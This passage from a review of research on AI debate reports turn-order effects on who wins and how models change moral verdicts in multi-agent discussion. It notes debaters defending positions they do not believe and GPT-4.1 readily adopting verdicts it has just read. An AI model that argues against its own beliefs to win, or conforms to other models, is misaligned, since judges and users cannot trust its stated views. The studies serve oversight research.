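In the sequential debates, the second debater had the last word and could reply to all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first could reply to only two. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates, and in five pairs the second debater won significantly more than the half expected without bias.

Carro and colleagues attribute the second debater's advantage to the speaking order, but the sides the debaters defended may also have contributed. The first debater chose its side with the invented judge in mind, so it often defended something it did not believe. The second debater had to take the other side. If both models in a pair chose the same side, whichever spoke first defended it, so reversing the speaking order did not separate the effect of order from the effect of the side. If the real judge shared the models' beliefs, the second debater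 would have won more often even if order made no difference.

Order can also favour the first speaker, as it did when Gemma-3-4B judged the debates about little-known discoveries. The researchers had made those debates simultaneous because of the results of the sequential debates. In simultaneous debates, experimenters can swap the speeches in each round and average the verdicts, which they can't do in sequential debates because the second speech replies to the first.

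### Blame in everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied the effect of turn order using a larger set of moral questions. The questions came from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The researchers chose the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most.

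GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed these dilemmas in pairs and in groups of three. Each model could blame the person who wrote the post, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. A discussion ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

In the simultaneous format, each model gave a verdict before reading the other's. The table shows how often each later changed its verdict.

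| Pair | Dilemmas on which the first-named model changed its verdict (%) | Dilemmas on which the second-named model changed its verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6 | 41.2 |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its answer in this format, but it behaved very differently when the models took turns. The two models agreed in the first round on nearly 90 per cent of dilemmas when Claude went first and on only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did, compared with 66 per cent when they answered independently.

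Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated separately how strongly models stick to their own verdicts and how strongly they follow other models' verdicts. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were about 8 times higher if it had already given that verdict. They also rose by a factor of about 9 for each other model that had given that verdict earlier in the same round. For Claude, that factor was 1.03, so the verdicts it had just read made almost no difference to its choice.

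The prospect of a discussion also affected some verdicts. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27 per cent of dilemmas when judging alone, but in 51 to 52 per cent when a discussion was to follow, even before it had read another model's verdict. A belief measured by questioning a model alone may therefore differ from the position the model takes in a debate. This is another reason to be cautious about the beliefs Carro and colleagues measured, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of their debaters.

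When models that had disagreed came to agree, the overlap in the values they cited rose by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. An appeal to a value such as personal autonomy may have changed a model's verdict, or the model may have changed its verdict first and then cited values that supported it.

### Discussing to agree and debating to win

Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to put finding the correct verdict first, and said they could change their minds but should not do so just to agree. There was no judge, and a model lost nothing by conceding, unlike in a zero-sum debate. When conceding means losing, a debater's final position may be weak evidence of whether the opponent's arguments convinced it.

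When Sachdeva and van Nuenen instead told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often. The share of simultaneous discussions between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended without agreement rose from 9.4 to 18.4 per cent. This setup was closer to a real debate, but neither model had to persuade a judge.

The results are more informative about AI judges, because each model had to decide whether the other's argument should change its verdict. GPT-4.1 seldom gave up a verdict it had already stated but readily adopted one it had just read. An AI judge that has to state its view before a debate may therefore be harder to persuade than one that doesn't. Experimenters could avoid this by questioning a separate copy of the judge about its beliefs. They can't do this with human judges, who may also become attached to a view they have stated.

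Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose dilemmas that people disagreed about, and some may have no single right verdict. Their results therefore show that the procedure affects the verdict, but not which procedure is best. Researchers could still test a proposed debate format with Kovařík and Carey's check, which reverses the speaking order. If a dilemma has one right verdict, a format that produces different verdicts depending on who speaks first must sometimes be wrong.

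*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, and 50 questions from an international set on political and social issues. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when told to be friendly, compared with 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. But their final choice was the same as their first in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

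Qian also found a smaller change that can't be seen in these choices. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly ever became less likely to repeat its choice after an objection, but in 46 of 55 cases its most likely rating of its own earlier argument fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". If an AI judge behaves the same way, developers who record only its choice will miss some of a debate's effect and won't reward an opponent's good objection.

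### Studies with human participants

As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether human judges of AI debates on moral or policy questions favour the debater that believes its own case. Several studies are similar, but each lacks an essential part of that test.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, held 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems built on three models. More than 3,000 people then compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI systems ranked above every student.

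The AI systems did much worse under formal debating rules, which decided the winner by tracking what each side had claimed, conceded or withdrawn. This suggests that people reward qualities that such rules do not, though a debater can win under the rules by stubbornly defending a bad position. Robinson and colleagues assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position and compared the debaters' skill, but did not test whether debaters argued better for what they believed.

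*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) reports that six people watched AI-generated debates on 20 topics, presented as Japanese rap battles. They changed their position in 63 of 120 cases, mostly by a small amount. The study had few participants and did not measure the debaters' beliefs, so it shows only that such debates can shift opinions.

In *DeliberationBench* (2026), each participant talked to a single AI model about a policy topic, so the study did not test debate. But it provides a useful comparison for questions without a reference answer. The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public answer the same questions before and after discussing an issue with balanced information.

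To test debate, experimenters could choose a policy on which such a poll had shifted opinion, have AI models debate it before new judges, and check whether the judges' views moved in the same direction. The poll would be an imperfect guide to what people would conclude after full reflection, since its participants might share a bias or lack important information. However, the experimenters would not have to decide for themselves which policy was better.
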